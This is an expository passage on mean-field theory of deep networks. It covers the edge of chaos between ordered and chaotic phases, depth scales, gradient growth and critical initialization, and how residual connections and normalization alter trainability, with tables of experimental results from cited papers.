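### Two inputs

Now send two nearly identical inputs through the same network. Suppose their pre-activations at some unit differ by a small amount δ. After the activation function, they differ by φ′ times δ, where φ′ is the slope of the function at that point. The next layer adds up these differences with random weights, and the biases cancel because both inputs receive the same ones. The average squared difference in the next layer is therefore σw² times the average of (φ′)²δ². In a very wide network δ is unrelated to the signal itself, so each layer multiplies the squared difference by

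χ₁ = σw² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²].

Large weights stretch differences between inputs, and saturation shrinks them, because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero and almost none for large signals. If χ₁ is below 1, differences between nearby inputs shrink and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, they grow and the network is in the chaotic phase. The line χ₁ = 1 is the edge of chaos. The Lyapunov exponent per layer is ½ ln χ₁, which is zero on this line. The factor of ½ is there because χ₁ applies to squared differences.

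Inputs that are further apart can be compared by their correlation C, which is 1 when their pre-activations are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Once both signals have reached their steady size, the squared difference between them is 2q*(1 − C). A second map, the correlation map, gives C in each layer from C in the layer before. It always has a fixed point at C = 1, since identical inputs stay identical, and the map's slope there is χ₁.

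In the ordered phase every pair of inputs ends at C = 1, so a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input. In the chaotic phase C = 1 is unstable, and all pairs settle at the same lower value, whether they began as near-duplicates or had nothing in common. Both phases therefore destroy information about which inputs were alike.

Like the magnet's transition, this one has a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is the weight variance, with the bias variance held fixed. The order parameter is the value that 1 − C settles at, which is zero throughout the ordered phase and rises continuously from zero as χ₁ increases past 1.

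### How deep a difference can travel

After ℓ layers a small squared difference has changed by the factor χ₁ raised to the power ℓ. It changes by a factor of e over ξ = 1/|ln χ₁| layers, and ξ is called the depth scale. The formula is the same as the one for the lifetime of a branching process, with χ₁ in place of the branching parameter. For a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, the two maps give:

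| Weight variance σw² | χ₁ | Depth scale ξ, in layers | Small squared difference after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.90 | 9.5 | about 0.5% of its starting value |
| 1.71 | 0.99 | about 100 | about 60% |
| 1.76 | 1.00 | infinite | unchanged |
| 2.29 | 1.10 | 10.5 | about 117 times its starting value |

The last figure holds only while the difference is small, because the difference stops growing once the pair reaches its steady correlation. In the chaotic phase, the pair approaches that correlation over a separate depth scale, which agrees with ξ close to the boundary.

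The critical region is narrow. To keep ξ above 100 layers, the weight variance must be between about 1.71 and 1.81, and for 1,000 layers the window is about ten times narrower. Small errors in the variance therefore matter in a very deep network, even though the phase itself makes little difference in a shallow one. The change from one phase to the other sharpens as layers are added, just as it sharpens in a magnet as its size increases.

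Neither phase is simply bad. Poole and colleagues were mainly interested in the chaotic one, where a smooth set of inputs such as a circle is stretched by a factor of √χ₁ per layer. The curve also keeps bending, so the output becomes an intricate function of the input. They proved that a tanh network with a single hidden layer cannot do this, because the length it can produce grows at most as the square root of its width. Random deep networks can therefore represent complicated functions, but this doesn't show that those functions are useful, and a network that separates near-duplicates so strongly also amplifies any noise in its inputs.

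### Why gradients obey the same factor

To follow gradients through the network, we track each unit's error signal, the rate at which the network's error changes with that unit's pre-activation. A small change in the pre-activation is multiplied by the slope φ′, then by the unit's weight to each of the N units in the next layer. The unit's error signal is therefore φ′ times a weighted sum of the next layer's error signals.

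Squaring and averaging gives the same two factors as before, E[φ′(√q* ζ)²] from the slope and σw² from the N weights, which each have variance σw²/N. Their product is χ₁. Each step back towards the input multiplies the average squared error signal by χ₁, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size on the critical line. In a 240-layer network with χ₁ = 0.9, the squared gradient in the first layer is about a hundred-billionth of its value in the last. With χ₁ = 1.1, it is about nine billion times its value in the last.

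This derivation treats the weights on the way back as independent of the weights on the way forward, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, but two checks suggest that it does little harm. First, they built random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 units and measured the gradients of the error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates that agreed well with the formula. The agreement was worse near the critical point, which they attributed mainly to the networks' limited size. Second, Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, points out that a random matrix and its transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped) stretch random vectors by the same factors. A gradient that starts in a random direction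 at the output therefore has the same distribution of sizes as the distance between two nearby inputs, at any width.

A single setting of the weights thus controls both whether differences in the early layers reach the output and whether errors at the output reach the early layers. This gives us reason to expect the critical point to matter for training.

### The activation function decides the shape of the boundary

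For tanh the boundary is a line in the plane of σw² and σb², and each steady signal size q* gives one point on it. The condition χ₁ = 1 gives σw² = 1/E[φ′(√q* ζ)²], and the variance map then gives the σb² that keeps the signal at q*. For q* = 1, the average of (φ′)² is 0.464 and the average of φ² is 0.394, so σw² is 2.15 and σb² is 1 − 2.15 × 0.394, or 0.15. As q* shrinks towards zero, the slope of tanh over the signal's range approaches 1, and the line ends at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0. The chaotic phase is on the side of the line with larger σw². Larger biases move the network towards the ordered phase, because they push every input in the same direction and drive units into saturation.

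For ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the boundary shrinks to the single point (σw², σb²) = (2, 0). ReLU's slope is 1 for half of all signals and 0 for the other half, whatever their size, so χ₁ is σw²/2 and the edge is at σw² = 2. At that value each layer adds σb² to the size of the signal, which grows without limit unless σb² is zero. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that the boundary is a single point for every function made of two straight lines that meet at zero.

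For ReLU, the critical point is at σw² = 2, which Kaiming He and colleagues had already recommended in 2015 because it keeps the size of the signal constant. The theory therefore makes no new prediction about where the critical point is. ReLU also has no proper chaotic phase. With zero bias, larger weights rescale every signal without changing the angle between any two, so above 2 the signals blow up while different inputs still become more aligned. For tanh, arithmetic on a single layer isn't enough to find the critical point, because χ₁ depends on q*, which in turn depends on both variances, so the theory does locate a boundary that could not have been read off in advance.

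Having χ₁ = 1 is also not sufficient. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, studied a ReLU that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, which saves computation by making most outputs zero. On its edge of chaos, the variance map has a slope of exactly 1 at its steady value q* and curves upwards. If a chance fluctuation lifts the signal variance slightly above q*, the variance then typically grows exponentially, and very deep networks of this kind almost always failed to train. Capping the outputs made q* stable again.

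Dropout, a technique that switches off random units each time the network processes an example, removes the critical point. Two identical inputs are processed with different units missing, so they stop being identical, and C = 1 is no longer a fixed point. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that this happens for any amount of dropout, and that the depth scale then stays finite at every weight variance. Dropout keeps adding new differences, which keeps the network off its transition, much as outside input does for a patch of cortex.

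### Tuning the mixture instead of the weights

In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) permanently assigned each unit one of two activation functions at the start, either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU given by x/(1 + e^(−x)). Their control parameter p is the fraction of units that receive Swish. They set the biases to zero and, for every p, reset the weight variance so that very small signals exactly keep their size. The next term in the calculation then determines what happens to larger signals.

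For a small signal of size q, the average squared output of tanh is about q − 2q², and that of Swish is about q/4 + 3q²/16. Tanh makes signals shrink with depth because its q² term is negative, and Swish makes them grow because its q² term is positive. In a very wide layer where a fraction p of the units are Swish and the rest are tanh, the two averages combine in proportion to the number of units of each kind. The q² terms therefore cancel when 2(1 − p) = 3p/16, which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91. Below this fraction the signal should fade as one over the depth, and above it the signal should grow.

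In simulated networks with 20 layers of 500 units and inputs of variance 1, the signal kept its size at p ≈ 0.83, and the Lyapunov exponent changed from negative to positive at about the same fraction. This is below the predicted 0.91 because the calculation assumes small inputs. Lesser and Chowdhury derived a first correction for input size, which lowers the prediction to 0.60 at variance 1, overshooting the simulated value. At an input variance of 0.05, where the approximation should be good, the corrected prediction is 0.90 and the simulated transition was at about 0.89.

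They also compared networks of several depths. The curves of signal size against p became steeper with depth, crossed near the critical fraction, and fell onto a single curve after rescaling with a depth scale inversely proportional to the distance from the critical fraction. This is finite-size scaling with depth as the size. The exponent is weak evidence on its own because it follows from the map. For small signals, each layer changes q by an amount proportional to (p − 32/35)q², so the total change depends on p and depth only through the product of (p − 32/35) and depth.

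A more telling check is the theory's prediction that a mixture of ReLU and tanh units should have no transition. ReLU's average squared output is exactly proportional to q, so it has no q² term to offset the one from tanh. Any share of tanh units, however small, should therefore make the signal fade. The simulations found no transition.

### What the network loses even on the line

On the critical line χ₁ is 1, which means that each layer preserves infinitesimal differences. Finite differences still shrink. Write ε for 1 − C. To the next order, the correlation map of any smooth activation function is

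ε in the next layer = χ₁ε − κε², with κ = ½ σw² q* E[φ″(√q* ζ)²],

where φ″ is the curvature of the activation function. On the line, this makes 1/ε increase by about κ in every layer. After many layers ε is therefore close to 1/(κℓ), where ℓ is the number of layers, whatever it was at the start.

At the point σw² = 1.76, σb² = 0.05, κ is about 0.16. If one pair of inputs starts with ε = 0.5 and another with ε = 0.05, then after fifty layers their ε values are about 0.10 and 0.036, so the ratio between them has shrunk from ten to less than three. As with correlations in the magnet, this power-law loss is much milder than the exponential loss in the ordered phase, but the network still loses information about how similar its inputs were.

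The loss is slower near the end of the line at (1, 0), where q* is small and tanh is almost straight. Hayou and colleagues calculated that a bias variance of 0.0025 gives a 1/κ of about 50, and they suggest choosing the point on the line where 1/κ roughly equals the network's depth. Much closer to that end, the units are all nearly linear, and the network can compute little more than a single layer could. ReLU does worse than smooth functions because its kink counts as very sharp curvature. Hayou and colleagues proved that ε falls as 9π²/(2ℓ²) at ReLU's critical point, which is 0.018 at layer 50, compared with 0.12 from 1/(κℓ) for the tanh network above.

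The same equation describes the chaotic side of the boundary. Setting ε equal in successive layers gives a steady value of (χ₁ − 1)/κ, so near the boundary the order parameter rises in proportion to the distance from it. This holds for any smooth activation function with a stable steady signal, and the choice of function affects the result only through χ₁ and κ. The order parameter of a branching process rises in the same way, because both systems have a state they can enter but never leave. A cascade that has died out cannot restart, and two inputs that have become identical cannot separate. Physicists call a transition into such a state an absorbing phase transition. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, showed that networks near the edge of chaos obey the scaling laws of these transitions, and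 successfully applied finite-size scaling to them.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, the layers are infinitely wide, and the network is untrained. Assuming infinite width causes only limited error. In a layer of 1,000 units, an average over units differs from its expected value by about 3%. Caesar finds that finite width shifts the critical line towards slightly larger weights, by about 8/N for tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, where N is the layer width.

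The assumption about training is much more serious. The derivation adds variances, which requires weights that are unrelated to one another and to the signals they multiply. Gradient descent adjusts the weights together in response to the data, so this is no longer strictly true after the first update, and nothing in the derivation keeps χ₁ at 1. Poole and colleagues suggest using the random network as a null model, a baseline for measuring what training has changed.

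## Does starting at the critical point make deep networks trainable?

Mean-field theory describes only untrained networks, but it suggests a limit on training. If training requires signals and gradients to cross every layer, networks much deeper than the depth scale ξ should be impossible to train.

### The depth limit

Schoenholz and colleagues tested this with tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers. They fixed the bias variance at 0.05 and varied the initial weight variance from 1, in the ordered phase, through the critical value of 1.76, to 4, far into the chaotic phase. They trained the networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and recorded the training accuracy after a fixed number of steps. Networks trained if they had no more than about 6ξ layers.

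After 6ξ layers in the ordered phase, a small squared difference has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. At a weight variance of 1.36, ξ is 9.5, so the 6ξ limit is about 57 layers. A 300-layer network needs a ξ of at least 50, so its weight variance can be at most about 0.09 below the critical value. A 10-layer network needs a ξ of only 1.7, and every ordered network in the experiment had at least that.

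The same limit fitted the two data sets, training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps, and two optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. RMSProp does this too, but also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient.

This is good evidence that very deep plain networks train only if they start near the boundary. The theory correctly predicted the control parameter, the location of the boundary, and the narrowing of the trainable window with depth, and changing the initial weight variance was enough to make training succeed or fail. The factor of six doesn't come from the theory, though. Schoenholz and colleagues estimated it from the data and did not explain it. They also tested only trainability. Their networks reached 100% accuracy on the training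 examples but only 55% on new CIFAR-10 images.

The limit may arise because gradients vanish or explode in the backward pass, or because the network erases the differences between its inputs in the forward pass. Without dropout, both problems develop over nearly the same number of layers close to the boundary. With dropout, these depths differ. In a single pass, dropout only rescales the weights, so a suitable weight variance can keep gradients stable at any depth, but the correlation between two inputs still has a finite depth scale. With 1% of units dropped, Schoenholz and colleagues could train networks of at most about 100 layers on MNIST. The depth scale of the correlations predicted the trainable region at dropout rates of 1%, 2% and 6%, so stable gradients were not enough to make deeper networks trainable.

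### A stronger condition than χ₁ = 1

In 2018, Lechao Xiao, Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Their networks had none of the shortcut connections or normalization layers that other very deep networks relied on. By the 6ξ rule, a network this deep needs a χ₁ within about 0.0006 of 1. Xiao and colleagues also imposed a stricter condition, dynamical isometry.

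The condition concerns the input-output Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the first layer into the resulting change in the last. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. The average of their squares is χ₁ raised to the power of the number of layers, so setting χ₁ to 1 keeps that average at 1, but individual singular values can still be far from 1.

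The squared singular values of a network's input-output Jacobian can differ enormously. Consider a linear network, which has no activation function, with Gaussian weights of variance 1/N, where N is the layer width. After one wide layer, the squared singular values range from 0 to 4. After 100 layers, each with far more than 100 units, the largest is about 270 and the geometric mean is e⁻¹⁰⁰, although the arithmetic mean is still 1. The network stretches a few directions strongly and flattens almost all the others. Gradient descent then has to use steps small enough for the steepest directions, which are far too small for the rest.

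Dynamical isometry requires all the singular values to be near 1. A linear network has this property if its weight matrices are orthogonal, which means they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A tanh network also needs small signals, so that the slope of tanh is close to 1. This places it near the end of the critical line at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0. A ReLU network cannot have the property with any weights, because about half its units have a slope of zero for any given input, which makes about half the singular values zero. Xiao and colleagues achieved isometry with convolutional kernels that were zero except at the centre, where they placed an orthogonal matrix.

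A comparison by Caesar gives an idea of how much the stronger condition helps. Tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units were initialized at the same point on the infinite-width edge of chaos, with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. After two passes through MNIST, average test accuracy was 89.3% for the Gaussian networks and 95.5% for the orthogonal ones. The Gaussian networks that reached 85% training accuracy took 504 steps on average, and the orthogonal ones took 112. Both kinds of network have the same depth scale in mean-field theory, since χ₁ was 1 for both.

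### Different points on the edge

Even with ordinary Gaussian weights, networks that start on the critical line do not all train equally well. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, asked which points on it are best. Tanh units are nearly linear for small signals and saturate for large ones, and both extremes limit what a layer can compute. Bukva and colleagues conjectured that a layer does best when its outputs are spread as evenly as possible between −1 and 1. For Gaussian pre-activations this happens at a variance of π²/12, or 0.82, which gives a line of settings

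σb² = 0.82 − 0.36 σw².

This "line of uniformity" crosses the edge of chaos at a weight variance of 2.00 and a bias variance of 0.104. Beyond the crossing, more and more units saturate, and the gradients through saturated units are close to zero.

Bukva and colleagues then trained MNIST networks with 100 layers of 784 units at points all along the edge. Points below the crossing and outside the nearly linear region all did about equally well. With a typical learning rate of 0.001, accuracy began to fall at a weight variance of about 2.5. With smaller learning rates, and so smaller training steps, the fall began at weight variances up to ten times the predicted one. On CIFAR-10 the fall was gradual. The entropy argument therefore gives a rough location for a slowdown but doesn't predict a sharp boundary. Networks with Swish, which doesn't saturate for large positive signals, showed no such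 fall in accuracy along the part of their edge that Bukva and colleagues could calculate.

They concluded that starting on the edge is "necessary but not sufficient" for the best training. It is necessary only for deep networks. The tiny networks they trained, with one or two layers of eight units, kept their accuracy up to weight variances far above the critical value.

### Biases as an external field

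Deeper networks can become hard to train at much smaller bias variances. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a different transition, which is in the strength of a single signal rather than the difference between two signals.

In an infinitely wide tanh network with zero biases, every signal fades to nothing with depth if the weight variance σw² is 1 or less. Just above 1, the signal's variance settles with depth at about ½(1 − 1/σw²). The signal strength is the square root of this, which is 0.07 at a weight variance of 1.01 and 0.14 at 1.04. The strength rises continuously from zero, but its slope against the weight variance is infinite at 1. Ghavasieh and colleagues call this slope the susceptibility, by analogy with a magnet's response to a field.

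Biases change this because they add signal at every layer. The signal strength is then above zero at any weight variance, its sharp corner becomes a smooth bend, and the susceptibility has a finite peak instead of diverging. An external field has the same effect on a magnet, producing some magnetization at every temperature and removing the transition. Larger biases lower the peak and eventually flatten it. The line of peaks meets the edge of chaos only at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0, while the edge continues to larger biases with an infinite ξ.

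Ghavasieh and colleagues trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units for ten passes through 25,600 MNIST images. The networks reached high training accuracy only where the susceptibility was large. As the bias variance grew, the trainable range of weight variances narrowed and moved upwards, and at a bias variance of 10⁻²·², about 0.006, no network trained. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The correlation between the position of the susceptibility peak and the onset of trainability was 98% on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the logarithm of the peak's height and the width of the trainable range was 83% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10.

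The first pair of correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. The peak, the onset and the edge of chaos all move to larger weight variances as the bias variance increases, so the edge's position would probably correlate strongly with the onset too. The narrowing of the trainable range is better evidence. Because ξ is infinite everywhere on the edge of chaos, the edge gives no reason to expect this narrowing.

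The failure at a bias variance of 0.006 also depends on the set-up. At 0.05, Bukva and colleagues found that networks with 784 units per layer learned efficiently up to a depth of about 270. Those networks were wider, and the deep ones used a learning rate ten times smaller. The limit that Ghavasieh and colleagues found is best read as what a network of that shape can learn in 2,000 steps at one learning rate.

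### Loss of similarity

Caesar explains the advantage of small biases differently. Even on the critical line, finite differences between inputs shrink at the rate κ, and they shrink faster further along the line, where the steady signal is larger.

Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, with similarities spread over a factor of a thousand, through random 40-layer tanh networks and estimated how well a pair's original similarity could be inferred from its final one. The estimate stayed flat as the steady signal variance q* increased to between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell. The fall began once the network had compressed the range of similarities by a factor of about e, which happens when κ times the depth is about 2. Caesar calls this limit the compression budget. The largest q* within the budget is 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96, and for deeper networks it falls in inverse proportion to the square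 root of the depth.

The budget of one factor of e comes from measurement rather than a derivation, but small training scans support it. Networks of several depths and widths did best at 0.5 to 1 times the budget. Tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units reached 87% to 90% test accuracy in that range, 82% at 2.3 times the budget and 36% at 3.5 times.

Compression also explains the failure in the 300-layer networks. On the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.006, q* is about 0.23 and κ is about 0.046. Over 300 layers, κ times the depth is about 14, seven times the value at which information starts to fall. The two accounts are therefore hard to tell apart in tanh networks, since both favour settings close to σw² = 1 and σb² = 0.

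Leaky ReLU networks can separate the effects of biases and compression. A leaky ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed slope between 0 and 1. Its critical point has zero bias variance whatever the slope, so there is never an external field, but compression is strong when the slope is small and weak when it is near 1. Caesar trained 96-layer leaky ReLU networks at their infinite-width critical points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. After two epochs (passes through the training data), average accuracy was 43% with a slope of 0.01 and 80% with a slope tuned for accuracy. With no external field, the difference can't come from biases, but compression can explain it. The budget isn't an absolute limit either, because the 270-layer networks at a bias variance of 0.05 exceeded it about twentyfold and still learned.

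Ghavasieh and colleagues also use avalanches as evidence for their transition. They define an avalanche as a run of layers in which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input. In untrained networks with 3,000 layers, zero biases and weight variances just above 1, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws, with exponents of 1.34 and 1.53 after extrapolation to infinite width. The sizes and durations also roughly satisfied the crackling-noise relation. Ghavasieh and colleagues match these exponents to those of Barkhausen noise, the crackle of a magnet in a changing field. But the exponents are also very close to 4/3 and 3/2, those of a simple random walk, which satisfies the relation without any phase transition.

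### The edge in a network of finite width

In Caesar's finite-width theory, each layer multiplies a small squared distance by a factor that fluctuates around χ₁. The fluctuations are proportional to 1/√N in a network with N units per layer. The logarithm of the distance is then a sum of random steps, one per layer, so it follows a random walk.

A product of random factors with an average of 1 usually shrinks. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. A network that draws each factor equally often loses a quarter of the squared distance every two layers and has about 6% left after 20 layers. The average over many networks still doesn't change, because the distance grows enormously in a few of them. The average logarithm of a fluctuating number is lower than the logarithm of its mean by about half the relative variance, which here is proportional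 to 1/N.

For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, the total shortfall is 1.68/N per layer, including smaller effects such as fluctuations in signal size. To keep the typical distance constant, ln χ₁ must therefore be 1.68/N instead of zero. Since ln χ₁ rises by about 0.21 per unit of weight variance there, the boundary moves up by about 8/N, or from 1.76 to 1.88 at a width of 64. Direct simulation gave a slightly larger shift, 0.14 instead of 0.12. The critical point for the average over networks shifts the other way, to a smaller weight variance. According to Caesar, this is why calculations of averages and simulations of single networks had disagreed about the shift.

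The effect on gradients is large. In networks of width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width edge, and 0.83 times on the corrected edge. The average on the infinite-width edge was 1.6, so the average alone would not have shown that gradients were shrinking in most networks.

Caesar turned these results into an initialization rule called Crinit. It uses the largest steady signal that the compression budget allows, places the network on the corrected edge at that signal, and scales the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size. The table compares the test accuracy of Crinit and other rules on MNIST. Each row covers 100 networks of width 64, trained for two epochs.

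| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers | 96-layer networks that reached 85% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, weight variance 1, no bias | 94.4% | 71.3% | 10 |
| Tanh, infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 89.3% | 88 |
| Tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% | 91 |
| Tanh, orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% | 100 |
| ReLU, weight variance 2 | 91.0% | 49.1% | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% (79 networks; the rest diverged) | 79 |

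The second row uses the same compression budget and first-layer scaling as Crinit but omits the finite-width correction, so the gap between the second and third rows measures what the correction adds. At 96 layers the gap is 0.9 percentage points, less than its statistical error of 1.2. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, with a thousand pairs of networks, accuracy was the same and Crinit networks took 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. So the correction makes little difference to training, even though it changes the typical gradient tenfold in the 96-layer example above. One reason is that the compression budget already keeps the correction to the weight variance small, at 0.03 for 32 layers and 0.07 for 96.

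Caesar attributes most of the gain over standard rules to the choice of point on the edge and to the first layer. The first-layer effect has little to do with criticality. Gradient descent changes smaller initial weights more relative to their size, and in tests on Fashion-MNIST this mattered more than the size of the signal entering the network. The better evidence for the corrected edge is the paper's search over weight variances for tanh networks without biases. The best values were 1.19 and 1.41 at the two depths, on either side of the corrected edge at 1.31, while the infinite-width value is 1.

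Correct initialization also has limits when a network is much deeper than it is wide. At a width of 32 and a depth of 96, no tanh network with Gaussian weights did well, and the best initialization rule averaged 68%. The random walk adds noise at every layer, and at this width and depth no allowed bias variance satisfied both the compression budget and the corrected edge.

### Adaptive optimizers

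The experiments so far used image classification. In *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, Sundberg and Furnstahl (2025) applied the theory to a small regression problem from physics, predicting the binding energy of an atomic nucleus (the energy needed to pull it apart) from its numbers of protons and neutrons. They trained ReLU and tanh networks of one to eight hidden layers with stochastic gradient descent in three versions: with critical initial variances and the theory's learning-rate scaling for each layer, with only the critical variances, and with neither.

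Networks with both critical settings reached the lowest error in nearly every case. For ReLU, networks with critical initialization had errors orders of magnitude lower than those with neither setting. The critical networks improved with extra layers, while the others stopped improving after two layers.

Sundberg and Furnstahl also tested the theory's prediction of the optimal ratio of depth to width, which was not fitted to their data. The predicted ratio is 0.034 for a ReLU network with one output, which means a width of about 115 for their four-layer networks. The lowest average error, 2.5 MeV, occurred at a width of 120. The error rose to 3.6 MeV at a width of 1,000 and to 35 MeV at a width of 20, where many networks failed to train. It was nearly as low, 2.6 MeV, at widths of 90 and 180, so the results support the predicted width only to within a factor of about two.

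The advantage of critical initialization disappeared when Adam replaced stochastic gradient descent. Adam is an adaptive optimizer that, like RMSProp, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It reached a typical error of about 1.2 MeV with or without critical initialization, while the best fully critical network trained with plain gradient descent reached 1.9 MeV. The theory correctly identified which settings suit plain gradient descent, but most practitioners use adaptive optimizers, and critical initialization didn't help them in a network this shallow.

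How far this escape extends probably depends on depth. An adaptive optimizer can enlarge a gradient that has shrunk, but it cannot restore differences between inputs that the layers have already erased. Eight layers erase little. Schoenholz and colleagues tested networks of up to 300 layers with RMSProp, which also rescales every step, and the networks were still trainable only to a depth of about 6ξ.

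## Do residual connections, normalization and attention remove the need for critical initialization?

Plain networks hundreds of layers deep train only if they are initialized near the edge of chaos, but few people use such networks. Nearly all deep networks in use today have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalization, which rescales signals to a standard size. Both change the factor by which each layer multiplies small differences between inputs, which moves or removes the boundary that mean-field theory predicts.

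### Adding the input back

A plain layer replaces its input x with some function F(x). A residual layer passes on x + F(x), where F(x) is the branch. Random weights make the branch unrelated to the input, so their contributions to a small squared difference add up:

factor per layer = 1 + σw² E[φ′(√q ζ)²]

The 1 comes from the copied input, and the second term is the factor for a plain layer. The sum cannot fall below 1, so gradients grow rather than vanish, at a rate that depends on the activation function.

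Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, calculated this speed. With tanh, every layer adds to the signal, so its size q grows in proportion to depth. As more units saturate, the average slope falls, and the factor at layer ℓ approaches 1 + 0.53σw/√ℓ. For σw = 1, that is 1.05 at layer 100 and 1.005 at layer 10,000. The squared gradient grows roughly as e^(1.06σw√ℓ), slower than an exponential in ℓ but faster than any power of ℓ. The correlation between two inputs also changes slowly. In the simplest version of the network, its distance from its final value shrinks roughly as ℓ^(−0.36), so about a fifth remains after 100 layers. In a plain tanh network away from the boundary, this distance shrinks exponentially.

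ReLU doesn't saturate, so its factor stays at 1 + σw²/2 in every layer and growth is exponential. In Yang and Schoenholz's simulations, which had a second set of weights in each branch, the signals grew too large for the computer to store after about 100 layers. Yet the weight gradients had the same size in every layer. A weight's gradient is the product of the signal entering it and the error signal coming back, and the incoming signal grows towards the output exactly as fast as the error signal grows towards the input.

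Yang and Schoenholz then trained residual networks of many depths on MNIST. For tanh, the largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy was about 170 divided by the depth, or 1.7 at 100 layers. The theory had predicted this inverse relation, but not the constant. For ReLU, accuracy was best just before the numbers overflowed, where gradients grew most, so choosing networks that keep gradients the same size would have missed the best ones. Distances between inputs were also largest there, and Yang and Schoenholz concluded that this separation mattered more than stable gradients.

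### Weakening the branch

The growth also stops increasing with depth if the branch is weak enough. If a ReLU network with L layers and a weight variance of 1 multiplies each branch by 1/√L, each layer's factor is 1 + 0.5/L. The product over the L layers is then about 1.65, whether L is 100 or 10,000. OpenAI used a version of this rule for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, dividing the initial weights at the end of each branch by the square root of the number of residual layers.

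*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) went further and multiplied each residual branch by a trainable number that starts at zero. The untrained network therefore passes its input through unchanged, which gives it dynamical isometry even with ReLU units. The first step of gradient descent can change only the multipliers, because the weights inside the branches do not yet affect the output.

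With this method, Bachlechner and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to 10,000 layers on a laptop. Their 32-layer networks fitted CIFAR-10 between 7 and 15 times faster than versions with residual connections alone, normalization alone or neither. Gains in final accuracy were smaller and less consistent. In ResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers with residual connections and batch normalization, the error on held-out images fell from 6.4% to 5.4% with 18 layers but rose from 6.3% to 6.6% with 56 layers.

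### What normalization does to the calculation

Layer normalization shifts and rescales the signals in a layer, separately for each input, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, worked out the consequences when it acts on the pre-activations. In a network without residual connections, the factor per layer becomes

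σw² E[φ′(ζ)²] / (σw² E[φ(ζ)²] + σb²)

The factor no longer depends on the signal size, and with zero biases it doesn't depend on the weight variance either. For ReLU both averages are ½, so the factor is exactly 1 and every weight variance is critical, not only σw² = 2. For tanh with zero biases the factor is 0.464/0.394 = 1.18, which gives a depth scale of only six layers. A tanh network is critical when the bias variance is 0.07 times the weight variance.

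Combining layer normalization with full-strength residual connections removes the boundary. The signal size q again grows in proportion to depth, and normalization divides by it, so the branch contributes a term proportional to 1/ℓ at layer ℓ. The squared gradient then grows as a power of depth, with an exponent of about 1.18 for tanh and 1 for ReLU when biases are zero. Doshi and colleagues proved that the depth scale is infinite for every choice of weight and bias variance.

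In their formulas, how gradients grow with depth depends on the architecture. The table gives the factor by which the growth of the squared gradient, from the output back to the first layer, changes when the depth increases from 100 to 200 layers. Every network has a weight variance of 1 and no biases.

| Architecture | Change in gradient growth, 100 to 200 layers |
|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | falls by a factor of about 10³⁰ |
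| Residual ReLU | rises by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Residual tanh | rises about 100-fold |
| Residual tanh with layer normalization | rises 2.2-fold |
| Residual ReLU with layer normalization | rises 2-fold |
| Residual ReLU, each branch multiplied by 1/√L | almost unchanged |

Doshi and colleagues trained 100-block MLP-Mixers, image networks made of fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10. With full-strength residual connections, the networks trained well from a variety of initializations. With the residual connections at half strength, they trained well only close to the critical line. This is good evidence for the theory, because changing only the strength of the residual connections made the networks sensitive to initialization again.

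*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) shows that batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of training examples, makes gradients explode exponentially with depth in a network without residual connections. No weight variance or activation function prevents this, although nearly linear units reduce it. This is probably because batch normalization removes what the examples in a batch have in common and stretches their remaining differences to a standard size, so the network cannot settle into the ordered phase.

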